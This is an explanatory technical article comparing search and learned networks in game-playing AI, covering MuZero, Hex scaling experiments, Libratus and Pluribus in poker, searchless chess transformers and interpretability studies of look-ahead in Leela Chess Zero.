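MuZero has three learned parts. The first turns the current position into a hidden state, a set of numbers that describes it. The second takes a hidden state and a move, and produces the next hidden state and any points scored. The third gives move probabilities and a value for a hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search looks ahead by applying the second part repeatedly. MuZero receives a list of legal moves for the current position, but inside the search it has no such list and no signal that the game has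 ended.

Training follows the real moves of a recorded game for five steps and compares MuZero's predictions at each step with the search's visit shares, the result and the points scored. The hidden state only has to support good predictions of these quantities and need not look like the board.

With 800 simulations a move, MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. DeepMind also trained it on 57 Atari video games, with 50 simulations a move. In 42 of them it beat the previous best program, R2D2, which learned without search. It scored nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player must complete a long sequence of correct actions before earning any points, so a program that learns from results has little to learn from if it never succeeds.

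Search during play helped MuZero much more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger as its search time rose from the 0.1 seconds used in training to 10 seconds. In Atari, more search brought only slight gains, which stopped at around 100 simulations, and MuZero already played well when it followed its policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the policy had internalised the benefits of search.

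That would mean search nearly stops mattering in Atari. But they also suggest that MuZero's predictions were less accurate in Atari than in Go, and looking ahead with an inaccurate model would help less even if the policy still had plenty to learn. Search gave a visible advantage throughout training in both Ms. Pac-Man, the one Atari game they examined closely, and Go, where the advantage was much larger.

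### The raw network against the full program

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered the raw network from AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run in a tournament against the full program and its predecessors. The programs that used search had five seconds per move.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, with search | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
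| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network | one evaluation a move | 3,055 |

The raw network was rated 89 Elo points below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which corresponds to winning about 37% of games between them. It was also rated above Fan Hui. Within two years, one evaluation of a network had come close to the strength that previously required a search on 176 GPUs. This supports absorption, but the Hex experiments are stronger evidence because AlphaGo Zero's network was also larger and better designed than its predecessors.

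AlphaGo Zero's raw network was 684 Elo points weaker than the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which predicts about one win in 50. Jang remarks that one network evaluation can do the work of the processors used in that match. He is describing modern Go programs, and this was not yet true of AlphaGo Zero.

Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap to the full AlphaGo Zero means that the raw network would win about one game in 210,000. Nobody could check this figure by direct play, since the ratings depend on results against programs of intermediate strength. But the gap is far too large for the rating method to explain, so the case against the network replacing search does not depend on the exact figure.

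The gap between the raw network and the full program had also grown since the original AlphaGo. The original's imitation network was rated 1,517 and the version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, a difference of 1,627 points. By 2017 the raw network had gained about 1,540 points, but the full program had gained about 2,040. These comparisons are rough because the hardware changed. The gap most likely grew because the better network also improved the search.

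The raw network's rating understates what the network had learned, because choosing the move with the highest probability uses the policy output but ignores the value output, v. A player that tried each legal move and compared the values of the resulting positions would use more of the network's knowledge, though it would also be doing a small search.

The gap in strength between search and the raw network does not always grow with training. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) measured it at three points in one training run on 9×9 Hex. A tree search with 800 simulations was 481 Elo points stronger than the raw network early on, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. For networks trained by the AlphaZero method, the final gap was 123 points on the 9×9 board and 269 on a 13×13 board. On a small board, a network may come so close to perfect play that search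 has less left to correct than on a larger board.

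## Hex and poker: how training and search trade against each other

On a 9×9 Hex board, search added 123 to 171 Elo points to a fully trained network, but those experiments did not measure how much extra training would have given the same gain. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) varied both training and search and found how much of one could substitute for the other.

Hex suits this experiment because the board can grow while the rules stay the same. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer of one neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. During training, every network searched 64 nodes (positions in the search tree) before each move. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training and had them play each other about 700 million times.

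Elo ratings in Hex can have a fixed reference point, because the 2020 version of MoHex can play perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones set MoHex's rating to 0, so a rating of −100 means the same distance from perfect play on every board size. The best of the trained networks matched MoHex.

### The fitted curves

For each board, Jones plotted the best rating that any network reached with a given amount of training. The ratings start flat at the level of random play, rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and level off at perfect play. With C for training compute in arithmetic operations and b for the length of the board's side, the rising part is

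Elo = 510 × log₁₀ C − 430 × b − 4,400

with a floor of 570 − 270b and a ceiling of 0. Ten times more training adds about 500 points. Making the board one row and one column larger takes away 430, and it takes about seven times more training to win them back (10^(430/510) ≈ 7). By this formula, perfect play needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations on a 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10^16 on a 9×9 board.

Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones well. Jones fitted the formula to the smaller boards alone and compared its predictions with the results on the boards left out. The error started small and fell roughly exponentially as Jones added more boards to the fit. A researcher could therefore have estimated the compute needed for strong 9×9 play from experiments that used much less. The test stopped at 9×9, the largest board on which MoHex plays perfectly, and it doesn't show that results in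 one game can predict results in another. But *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) cites work by Neumann and Gros that found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago.

Jones compares the slope to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice the compute wins two thirds of the time. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) notes that independent sampling of this kind gains exactly 400 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute. Jones's networks gained about 500, so training did somewhat better than making more independent attempts. Jones acknowledges that the resemblance may be a coincidence.

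### Ten times the training for a fifteenth of the search

Jones then varied the search used by snapshots trained on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 nodes a move. For a given rating, ten times more training compute reduced the search compute needed by a factor of about fifteen, down to a minimum of one node. A network that needed 64 nodes would need about four after ten times more training, if its size stayed the same, and no search at all after another tenfold increase. At this rate, increasing search from 1 to 512 nodes is equivalent to about 200 times more training.

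Jones had expected compute to be much more effective in search than in training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones points out that a search needs to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up.

This is clear evidence that training can absorb the work of search, and it includes a measured rate at which one replaces the other. The search could shrink to nothing because networks can learn perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board. The experiment can't show whether the same rate would hold in a game like Go, where even the best networks remain far from perfect.

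### When the extra training pays for itself

Suppose training costs 1 unit and all the searches the system will ever run cost S units. Ten times more training raises the first cost to 10 and lowers the second to S/15. The total falls only if

10 + S/15 < 1 + S, which means S > 9 × 15/14 ≈ 9.6

So the extra training reduces total compute only if search, over all uses, would otherwise have taken more than 9.6 times as much compute as the original training.

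For Hex, the break-even point can be counted in moves. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which refits some of Jones's data, gives a figure of about 4.12 million operations per node for a network with two layers of 128 neurons. A 64-node search then takes about 264 million operations. If the first training run took 10^15 operations (a figure chosen for illustration), the program would have to play about 37 million moves before the longer run saved computation overall. That is at least 900,000 games, since one player makes at most 41 moves on a 9×9 board.

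The next step, from 10 units of training to 100, is much harder to justify. It takes another 90 units, but the previous step has already removed most of the search. It therefore reduces the total only if the original search used more than about 1,450 units, and each further step multiplies that threshold by 150.

If the same rate holds for increases in training compute smaller than tenfold, search compute falls in proportion to C^−1.18, where C is training compute. Total compute is then lowest when training uses 1.18 times as much as search, or about 54% of the total. This calculation ignores that a developer might train for longer to get faster answers.

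Distillation therefore saves compute when a system will face many similar problems. If a problem needs solving only once, the extra training is worthwhile only if that one search would use almost ten times as much compute as the whole original training run. Jones tested the networks on the game and board size they had trained on, so extra training may replace much less search on problems unlike the training data.

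### Has anyone measured the rate again?

Recent work mostly repeats Jones's figure. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still equates ten times the training with fifteen times the search. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) also cites the trade-off, but finds only limited evidence of anything similar in language models.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) offers a partial check from a harder game. Its small network, trained from scratch for two and a half days on eight GPUs, rated 1,658 Elo without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, an average gain of about 320 points for each tenfold increase in search. Jones's figures for Hex imply about 425 (500 divided by log₁₀ 15). The comparison is loose because the two games use different rating scales and the chess experiment did not measure how much search could replace training at a fixed strength.

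The chess network's training had also reached a plateau, and *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* predicts only modest gains from continuing. Ten times more training can replace fifteen times the search only while more training still improves the network. After a plateau like this one, it will replace much less.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In poker, search during play made a much larger difference than most researchers had expected. The main test game was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, in which two players each hold two private cards, share up to five public ones, and can bet any amount over four rounds. It has about 10^161 decision points, so programs shrank it by grouping similar hands and allowing only certain bet sizes. They then computed a strategy for the smaller game by self-play. This strategy, called a blueprint, was a large table rather than a neural network.

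*RL for LLMs* (Brown, 2026) describes the annual computer poker competition of those years as a contest to scale up models. Noam Brown worked on poker programs at Carnegie Mellon University before joining OpenAI. In 2015 the university's program Claudico lost to four professionals by 91 thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand, where the big blind is the larger compulsory bet.

Libratus, its successor, beat four specialist professionals in January 2017 by 147 mbb a hand over 120,000 hands. It usually followed its blueprint for the first two betting rounds. From the third round, it built and solved a more detailed model of the rest of the hand during play. The blueprint grouped 55 million third-round situations into 2.5 million buckets, but the search treated each situation separately.

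Many things changed between Claudico and Libratus, so the two matches don't isolate the effect of search. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* reports a better test, in which different versions of Libratus played Baby Tartanian8, the 2016 computer champion. The blueprint alone lost by 8 mbb a hand, with a margin of error of 15. With search, Libratus won by 63, give or take 28. The gain of 71 was far larger than the 12 mbb by which Baby Tartanian8 had beaten the next strongest program. Training Libratus took 3 million processor-core hours and cost about $100,000, but without search Libratus had no measurable lead over the older program.

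Pluribus beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019. Brown's *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games* reports that it cost less than $150 to train and ran on 28 processor cores, while Libratus had used 1,200. Better algorithms explain part of the saving. Pluribus also didn't search to the end of the hand. For a related two-player experiment, *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) estimated that solving to the end would have made the search problem about 10,000 times larger.

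### Why hidden information changes the search

A chess program can find the best move from the current position alone, but a poker program can't. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) explains this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how the coin lands and can either sell it or play. Selling is worth +$0.50 if the coin landed heads and −$0.50 if tails. If player 1 plays, player 2 guesses the side, and player 1 loses $1 if the guess is right and wins $1 if it is wrong.

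Player 2 does best by guessing heads 25% of the time and tails 75%. Playing is then worth exactly as much to player 1 as selling, whichever way the coin landed. Swapping the two sale prices leaves the guessing game unchanged, but player 2 should now guess heads 75% of the time. Player 2's best strategy in the guessing game therefore depends on what player 1 could have earned by selling instead.

A search that ignores this can weaken the strategy. The simplest method, known as unsafe solving, assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far and uses that to work out which hands they probably hold. An opponent who plays differently can exploit that assumption. In one of Brown and Sandholm's test games, unsafe solving made the strategy almost ten times easier to beat than it was without search. Safe methods let an imaginary opponent choose, for each possible hand, between playing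 on against the new strategy and taking the value that hand had under the blueprint. The solver then has to find a strategy that works against all the hands together.

Stopping the search early causes another difficulty. Brown uses a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the stakes double if either player chooses scissors. The best strategy is rock 40%, paper 40% and scissors 20%, and each choice is worth 0 against a perfect opponent. A search that stops after the first player's choice and uses those zeros as the values of the choices cannot distinguish this mix from any other. If it settles on 80% rock and 10% each for paper and scissors, an opponent who always plays paper wins an average of 0.6 per game.

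Pluribus dealt with this by giving each stopping point several values, for different ways the opponent might continue. ReBeL, a later program, used a value network that takes the probabilities of all possible hands as input. It trained this network on the results of its own searches, applying AlphaZero's training loop to poker.

### What Brown's comparison measured

Brown often sums up the poker work by saying, as in a 2024 talk reported by VentureBeat, that letting a program think for 20 seconds improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The "model" was a blueprint, whose size depended on the number of buckets. According to Brown's 2026 slides, the plot behind the comparison came from a "medium-sized poker game" in the 2017 paper, so it did not come from the full game that Libratus played.

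That paper measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to the strongest possible opponent than perfect play would, so lower is better. The table gives it in mbb per hand for three simplified games, with search done by the safe method.

| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets, no search | 200 buckets, with search | Most buckets, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em (up to 30,000 buckets) | 88.7 | 9.1 | 10.2 | 2.3 |
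| Large flop hold'em (up to 30,000) | 283.7 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 9.8 |
| Turn hold'em (up to 20,000) | 684.6 | 345.5 | 116.8 | 72.6 |

In the two flop games, searching from the smallest blueprint was almost as good as using a blueprint 150 times larger. In turn hold'em, it was about three times better than a blueprint 100 times larger.

Brown's figure probably extends the turn hold'em trend. Going from 2,000 to 20,000 buckets reduced exploitability from 465 to 346. If every further tenfold increase reduced exploitability by the same proportion, a blueprint without search would need about 180,000 times more buckets to reach 72.6. At the average rate of improvement since 200 buckets, it would need about 37,000 times more. But no such blueprint could exist, because turn hold'em has only about 55 million situations to sort into buckets for each sequence of bets. That is less than 2,800 times the 20,000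 buckets, and with one bucket for each situation the grouping would cause no errors.

So the figure of 100,000 reflects how slowly larger blueprints were improving, and is not a measured rate of exchange between search and blueprint size. The direct comparisons in the flop games are closer to the Hex result, where 512 nodes of search were worth about 200 times more training, though blueprint size and training compute are different measures. Search also fixed a particular weakness of these blueprints by separating hands that they had grouped together. A neural network that could tell similar hands apart might have left less for search to correct.

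### Games with more hidden information

In hold'em an opponent can hold only 1,326 different hands, few enough for a search to consider them all. Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identities of their 40 pieces, has over 10^33 possible arrangements. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained a network to guess the hidden pieces. Their program, Ataraxos, samples likely arrangements, plays out its candidate moves under each, and adjusts its policy for that one decision. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player. Training it cost a few thousand dollars, while earlier efforts had cost millions without reaching that level. The training method and the search were both new, so the match doesn't show how much the search contributed.

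A trained policy can also be enough to beat people at a game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a network trained for seven days on four GPUs to play an online strategy game. The network beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, apparently without search during play. This isn't evidence that training can replace search, since search might still have made the network stronger.

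## Chess: engines that still search and networks that do not

Chess is a more direct test of the replacement claim than Hex or poker, because several groups have trained networks specifically to play it without search. These networks can be compared with the strongest chess programs, known as engines. The two best-known engines, Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish, both still search. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project that recreated AlphaZero's method, combines a large network with Monte Carlo tree search. Stockfish combines a small network with a very fast alpha-beta search.

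### Stockfish: a learned evaluation inside a fast search

Alpha-beta search is the shortcut Deep Blue used. Suppose the program finds that one move leaves it 0.3 pawns ahead against best play. It then tries a second move, and the first reply it examines leaves it a pawn behind. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't improve its evaluation. With 35 choices a turn, looking eight turns ahead means evaluating about 2.3 trillion positions. If the program always examines the best moves first, alpha-beta needs only about 3 million.

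After losing to AlphaZero, Stockfish kept improving with its hand-written evaluation. Its developers rated version 11, released in January 2020, as 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost. That is more than AlphaZero's margin in either published match, although the two programs never played each other again.

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network called NNUE, of a type first used in shogi. According to *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, they trained it on the evaluations that moderate-depth searches gave for millions of positions, which is a form of distillation. The network runs quickly on an ordinary processor because each move changes only a few of its inputs, so the program can update its previous calculation instead of starting again.

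The network roughly halved Stockfish's search speed, to a little over 50 million positions a second, but Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reported a gain of about 100 Elo points. Doggers's *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* put the gain at about 130 for the finished release. This is good evidence for guidance, because Stockfish used the same kind of search and processor yet played better while examining about half as many positions. Some of the gain may have come from other adjustments, since the developers retuned the rest of the engine for the network.

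Stockfish's developers did not cut back its search as its judgement improved. In 2024 they dropped the hand-written evaluation altogether. Version 18, from 2026, can search over 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware, compared with about 60 million for the version in AlphaZero's 2018 tests. Faster hardware probably explains much of that increase.

The Stockfish developers trained version 19, released in September 2026, on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from its rival Leela. That network had learned from Leela's own searches, so the judgement Stockfish uses in its search now comes partly from another program's search. Version 19 gained up to 44 Elo points over version 18.

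### ChessBench: training a network to copy Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of Stockfish's strength a network could learn to reproduce without searching. They built a dataset, ChessBench, from about 530 million different positions in 10 million games that people had played on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position and estimated the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion labelled examples and took the equivalent of about 8,900 days on a single processor.

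Stockfish gives its score, x, in hundredths of a pawn. The team converted it to a winning percentage with a standard formula:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368x))

A one-pawn lead becomes 59%, and a three-pawn lead 75%. The team divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the right bin. They compared three ways of turning Stockfish's judgements into a player:

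- An **action-value** network takes a position and one legal move, and predicts the winning percentage after that move. To play, it runs once for every legal move and picks the highest.
- A **state-value** network takes only a position. To play, it evaluates the position after each legal move and picks the one that is worst for the opponent.
- A **policy** network predicts Stockfish's preferred move directly, so it needs to run only once.

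Ruoss and colleagues count all three as searchless, though the value networks do look one move ahead.

In tests with a small model of 9 million parameters (adjustable numbers), the action-value version solved 83.3% of a set of chess puzzles, the state-value version 77.5% and the policy version 65.7%. Much of this difference came from the amount of data, because each position supplies about 30 action values but only one best move. A policy label also doesn't show whether the second-best move was nearly as good or a blunder.

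The largest model had 270 million parameters and used action values. It reached a rating of 2,895 against people at blitz, in which each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Memorisation can't explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data.

The paper describes the model's rating of 2,895 against people as grandmaster level, but against other programs on Lichess the same model rated only 2,299. People tend to resign lost positions, while programs play on, so the network has to finish the win. Programs may also exploit its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. People and programs rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be on the same scale. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for searchless networks because online ratings run well above those from face-to-face chess,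 and nobody has tested these networks in slow games.

### How much strength the network lost

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero and Leela, each with and without search. The versions with search used 400 simulations per move.

| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |
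| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | – | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | – | – | 2,711 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds for each position | – | – | 2,935 |

The ChessBench model finished 412 Elo points below the version of Stockfish that had labelled its data, so the model should score about 8.5% against that version. The labelling version split its time evenly among all legal moves, which wastes most of the time on bad ones. Stockfish gained another 224 points when its own search allocated about the same total time.

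The searchless model was much stronger than AlphaZero's networks without search, but 171 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations, and it still used about 60% as much computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) estimates that the searchless model uses 427 billion operations to choose a move, while one evaluation of AlphaZero's network takes 1.77 billion, or about 708 billion for 400 simulations.

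A different training target brought the model's results closer to AlphaZero's. The original target treated one bin as correct and all the others as equally wrong, so predicting 61% instead of 60% was penalised as heavily as predicting 5%. In *Stop Regressing*, Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024) spread the target over neighbouring bins with a bell curve. If Stockfish's estimate falls in the middle of a bin, that bin gets about 50% of the target, the bins on either side get 23% each, and the next two get 2% each. With this target, the 270-million-parameter model nearly matched AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

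That result was for puzzles, which are a poor guide to strength in whole games. Ruoss and colleagues adopted the same target for the model in the table, which solved 95.4% of their 10,000 puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with search. In the tournament, however, the model was rated 171 points below AlphaZero with search, which corresponds to an expected score of only 27% against it. Miłosz and colleagues later trained a strong searchless network on puzzles alone, which raised its puzzle accuracy from 93.9% to 96.8% but lowered its playing strength by 258 Elo points.

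### Winning positions that the network fails to win

The ChessBench model sometimes failed to win games that it had almost won. Its training data gave every forced checkmate a value of 100%, however many moves it took. In one game, the smallest model could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. That move would still have won, but the network doesn't store a plan between moves, so it may start a different one on the next move. If this happens repeatedly, the model can end up with a draw or eventually blunder.

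For play on Lichess, the team fixed this weakness by using Stockfish. When both the model and Stockfish rated the model's best five moves above 99%, the program played whichever of them Stockfish rated highest. The Lichess ratings therefore include a little help from a searching engine. The weakness is only slight evidence about what networks can learn in general, because labels that recorded the distance to mate might have avoided it.

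The model's input also contained only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a position was about to occur for the third time, which makes the game a draw. The team added a rule to catch immediate repetitions, but the model still couldn't plan to avoid them.

A more serious limit appears when the starting position changes. In Chess960 (Fischer Random), the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the 270-million-parameter model falls towards amateur level in this version of the game. It was trained on ordinary games, and without search it could not check its judgement against the consequences of its moves.

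Long forced wins are hard even for better searchless networks. Miłosz and colleagues tested a recent Leela network, using only its policy, on puzzles with a forced mate:

| Moves to mate | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The network has to find a winning move at every turn, so some of the decline comes from having more chances to make a mistake. But the moves also get harder. If a correct first move in a mate-in-five leads to a typical mate-in-four, the network finds that first move only about 75% of the time (58.0 / 77.2). For a mate-in-two, the same calculation gives 99%.

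On the wider set of puzzles, when the network chose the wrong move, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. A search of only its top two or three moves might therefore correct many of these mistakes, provided it looked far enough ahead to show which move was best.

### Stronger networks without search

Monroe and Chalmers got better results by changing both the network and its teacher. Their transformer takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns how squares relate in chess, so it can treat opposite corners, which share a diagonal, as closely connected. They trained it on 500 million games that Leela had played against itself, searching 600 positions per move.

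Their largest model was rated 2,347 using its policy alone and 2,385 using its value output, compared with 2,299 for the ChessBench model. The policy needs only one evaluation per move, so it used about a thirtieth of the computation that the ChessBench model used.

The network also correctly evaluated some positions that Stockfish's search misjudged. In one game between engines, Leela was losing but could build a fortress, a defensive setup that the opponent can't break through. The network gave 92.8% probability to the only move that held the draw. After searching 11 billion positions, Stockfish still put Leela's opponent ahead by the equivalent of seven pawns. The example shows that some long-term features are easier to recognise than to search for, but Monroe and Chalmers chose it to illustrate a strength of the network, so it can't be used to estimate how often networks beat a deep search.

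A newer version of this design came close to matching AlphaZero with a small search. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings of 2,374 for its policy and 2,466 for its value output, on a scale where the ChessBench model is fixed at 2,299. AlphaZero with 400 simulations rated 2,470 in the earlier tournament. If the two tournaments are comparable, the new network plays about as well by evaluating each legal move once, with roughly a fifth of the computation. But it is also about seven times larger than AlphaZero's network and has a better design, so its training data can't explain all of its strength. And 400 simulations is a tiny search for AlphaZero, which examined about 60,000 positions a second in its matches.

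The same network also made Leela stronger with search. It was rated 278 points higher than an older Leela network of about the same size when both played from their policies alone, and over 100 points higher when both searched. The smaller gain with search might mean that search had less left to correct. But frequent draws between strong engines also compress rating differences, so these figures aren't enough to determine whether the gap between play with and without search is closing.

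Training these networks to play well without search, rather than to imitate a search, has brought only small gains so far. Miłosz and colleagues point out that visit counts are an imperfect target for a player that can't search. A search may visit a risky move often because it can calculate the consequences, while a searchless player might do better with a safer move. They had a released Leela network play against itself without search and rewarded moves that improved its estimated chance of winning. The best of many versions gained 17 Elo points, with a margin of error of 8. The run lasted only 2,000 training steps, so longer training might do more.

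Search can also fail to make up for a weak network. *CHSM8* (2026), which introduces a family of chess transformers, also tested another model, ChessLFM. Searching three moves deep raised ChessLFM's rating from 1,687 to 2,001 but took about 30 times as long per move. In the same tests, the ChessBench models rated between 2,403 and 2,584 without search. These ratings come from games against Stockfish, and the ChessBench models' ratings are higher than in ChessBench's own tournament, which is another reason not to compare ratings across different tests.

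### Where the ratings stand in 2026

The strongest engines all still search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) reports ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela on 19 April 2026, from the Computer Chess Rating Lists for games at 40 moves in 15 minutes. Volunteers compile the lists by running thousands of games between engines.

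In September, Stockfish and Leela were much closer on the same group's list for Fischer Random chess. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 4,093 and Leela 4,080, with an error margin of 21 points for Leela. Another searching engine, Reckless, was first with 4,101. Testing of Stockfish 19 was only starting. Each list has its own scale, so the 400-point difference from April's ratings doesn't measure how much the engines improved.

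Results between Stockfish and Leela also depend on the format and hardware. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues report that Leela beat Stockfish in the final of one cup at the Top Chess Engine Championship and won two other events there. But a poster in the forum thread *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* (2026) notes that Stockfish won the championship's last six finals against Leela. Stockfish runs on ordinary processors and Leela on graphics cards, and other posters disagreed about whether the match conditions were fair.

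These lists can't show how much the engines would lose without search, because searchless networks were rated in different tests. The closest comparison is the ChessBench tournament, in which 400 simulations added 440 points to Leela's value network and 566 to its policy network. That version of Leela is now old, but it searched far fewer positions per move than Leela does in competition.

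## Inside the networks of Leela Chess Zero and KataGo: what was learned and where it fails

There are two ways a network might play strong chess without searching. It might recognise patterns in the current position, such as a knight that can attack two pieces at once, and choose the move that usually goes with them. Or it might work out what would happen after particular moves, a kind of compressed search. Playing strength doesn't show which method a network uses, so researchers have examined the calculations inside Leela's networks. Others have looked for chess and Go positions where learned judgement fails.

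### Future moves inside Leela's network

In activation patching, researchers run a network on two nearly identical positions and copy some of its internal numbers, called activations, from one run into the other. If the network's choice changes a lot, those activations carried information that the choice depended on.

In probing, researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict a particular fact, such as a future move, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information, though the network may not use it.

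Leela's transformer networks suit both methods because they keep a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied only the policy of one such network, which has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker Leela network did not.

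They count each player's turn as one move, so the third move is the starting player's second. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though the knight goes to a different square.

For each puzzle, the team made a small change to the board that altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. They then patched one square at a time. Patching the destination of the third move, at layer 10, cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among the squares that had no part in the first move, the third move or the change to the board, the most influential cut the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower 50% to 37%.

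Leela's network is a transformer, so it passes this information between squares through attention heads. It has 360 of them, each with 4,096 weights, one for each possible pair of squares. In one head, the team set to zero the single weight that carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. This reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together.

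Other heads follow the way a knight, bishop or rook moves. Jenner and colleagues blocked the heads for the relevant piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, so the network could not use them to work out what the piece would do there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

A probe identified the third move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a network with random parameters, so the first probe was reading information the network had learned.

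Together, these results are strong evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the current one. They don't show how often it does so. Only 2.5% of the original puzzles passed the filter. In 83% of those, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of all the puzzles. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the best line in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares it with alternatives, as a search would.

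This network had learned from searches by an earlier Leela, so its look-ahead may be a compressed form of that search. The study can't show that learning from search produced the look-ahead, because it had no comparison network trained on human games.

### How far the look-ahead reaches

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied longer lines in the same network. Patching showed that the destination of the fifth move affected the network's choice in most types of five-move puzzle. On 2,200 seven-move puzzles, a probe could still recover some information about the seventh move, but with low accuracy. The seventh move is the player's fourth, so the look-ahead fades at about the length of a mate in four.

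Cruz also tested whether the network compares alternative lines, using 609 positions in which it gave two first moves about equal probability. Disturbing the activations for the third move of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is some evidence that the network compares the consequences of two moves, although the effects were smaller than in puzzles with one best line.

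The mechanism depends heavily on the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player then moves to a different square. It responds to this pattern whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five, so the network has learned something more general than a list of puzzle solutions. When all three moves go to different squares, no single head has a strong effect. A minimax search applies the same procedure to every position, but this network doesn't seem to. Cruz says that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

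### Correct moves that the network rejects

The network sometimes ranks the right move first partway through its calculation and then plays another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) switched off the contributions of later layers to see which move the same Leela network would play at each stage. Its strength rose slowly through the middle layers and sharply at the end, from 1,117 Elo three layers before the last to 2,268 for the full network.

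Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 23,601 hard puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 "forgotten" ones, in which some intermediate layer preferred the correct move but the final output did not. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate, half of them in two moves, and 87% involved a sacrifice. The network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one.

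An intermediate layer could find the right move by luck, so the team repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same pattern as on solved puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. A probe identified the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. The look-ahead was therefore still working, but something later in the network outweighed it.

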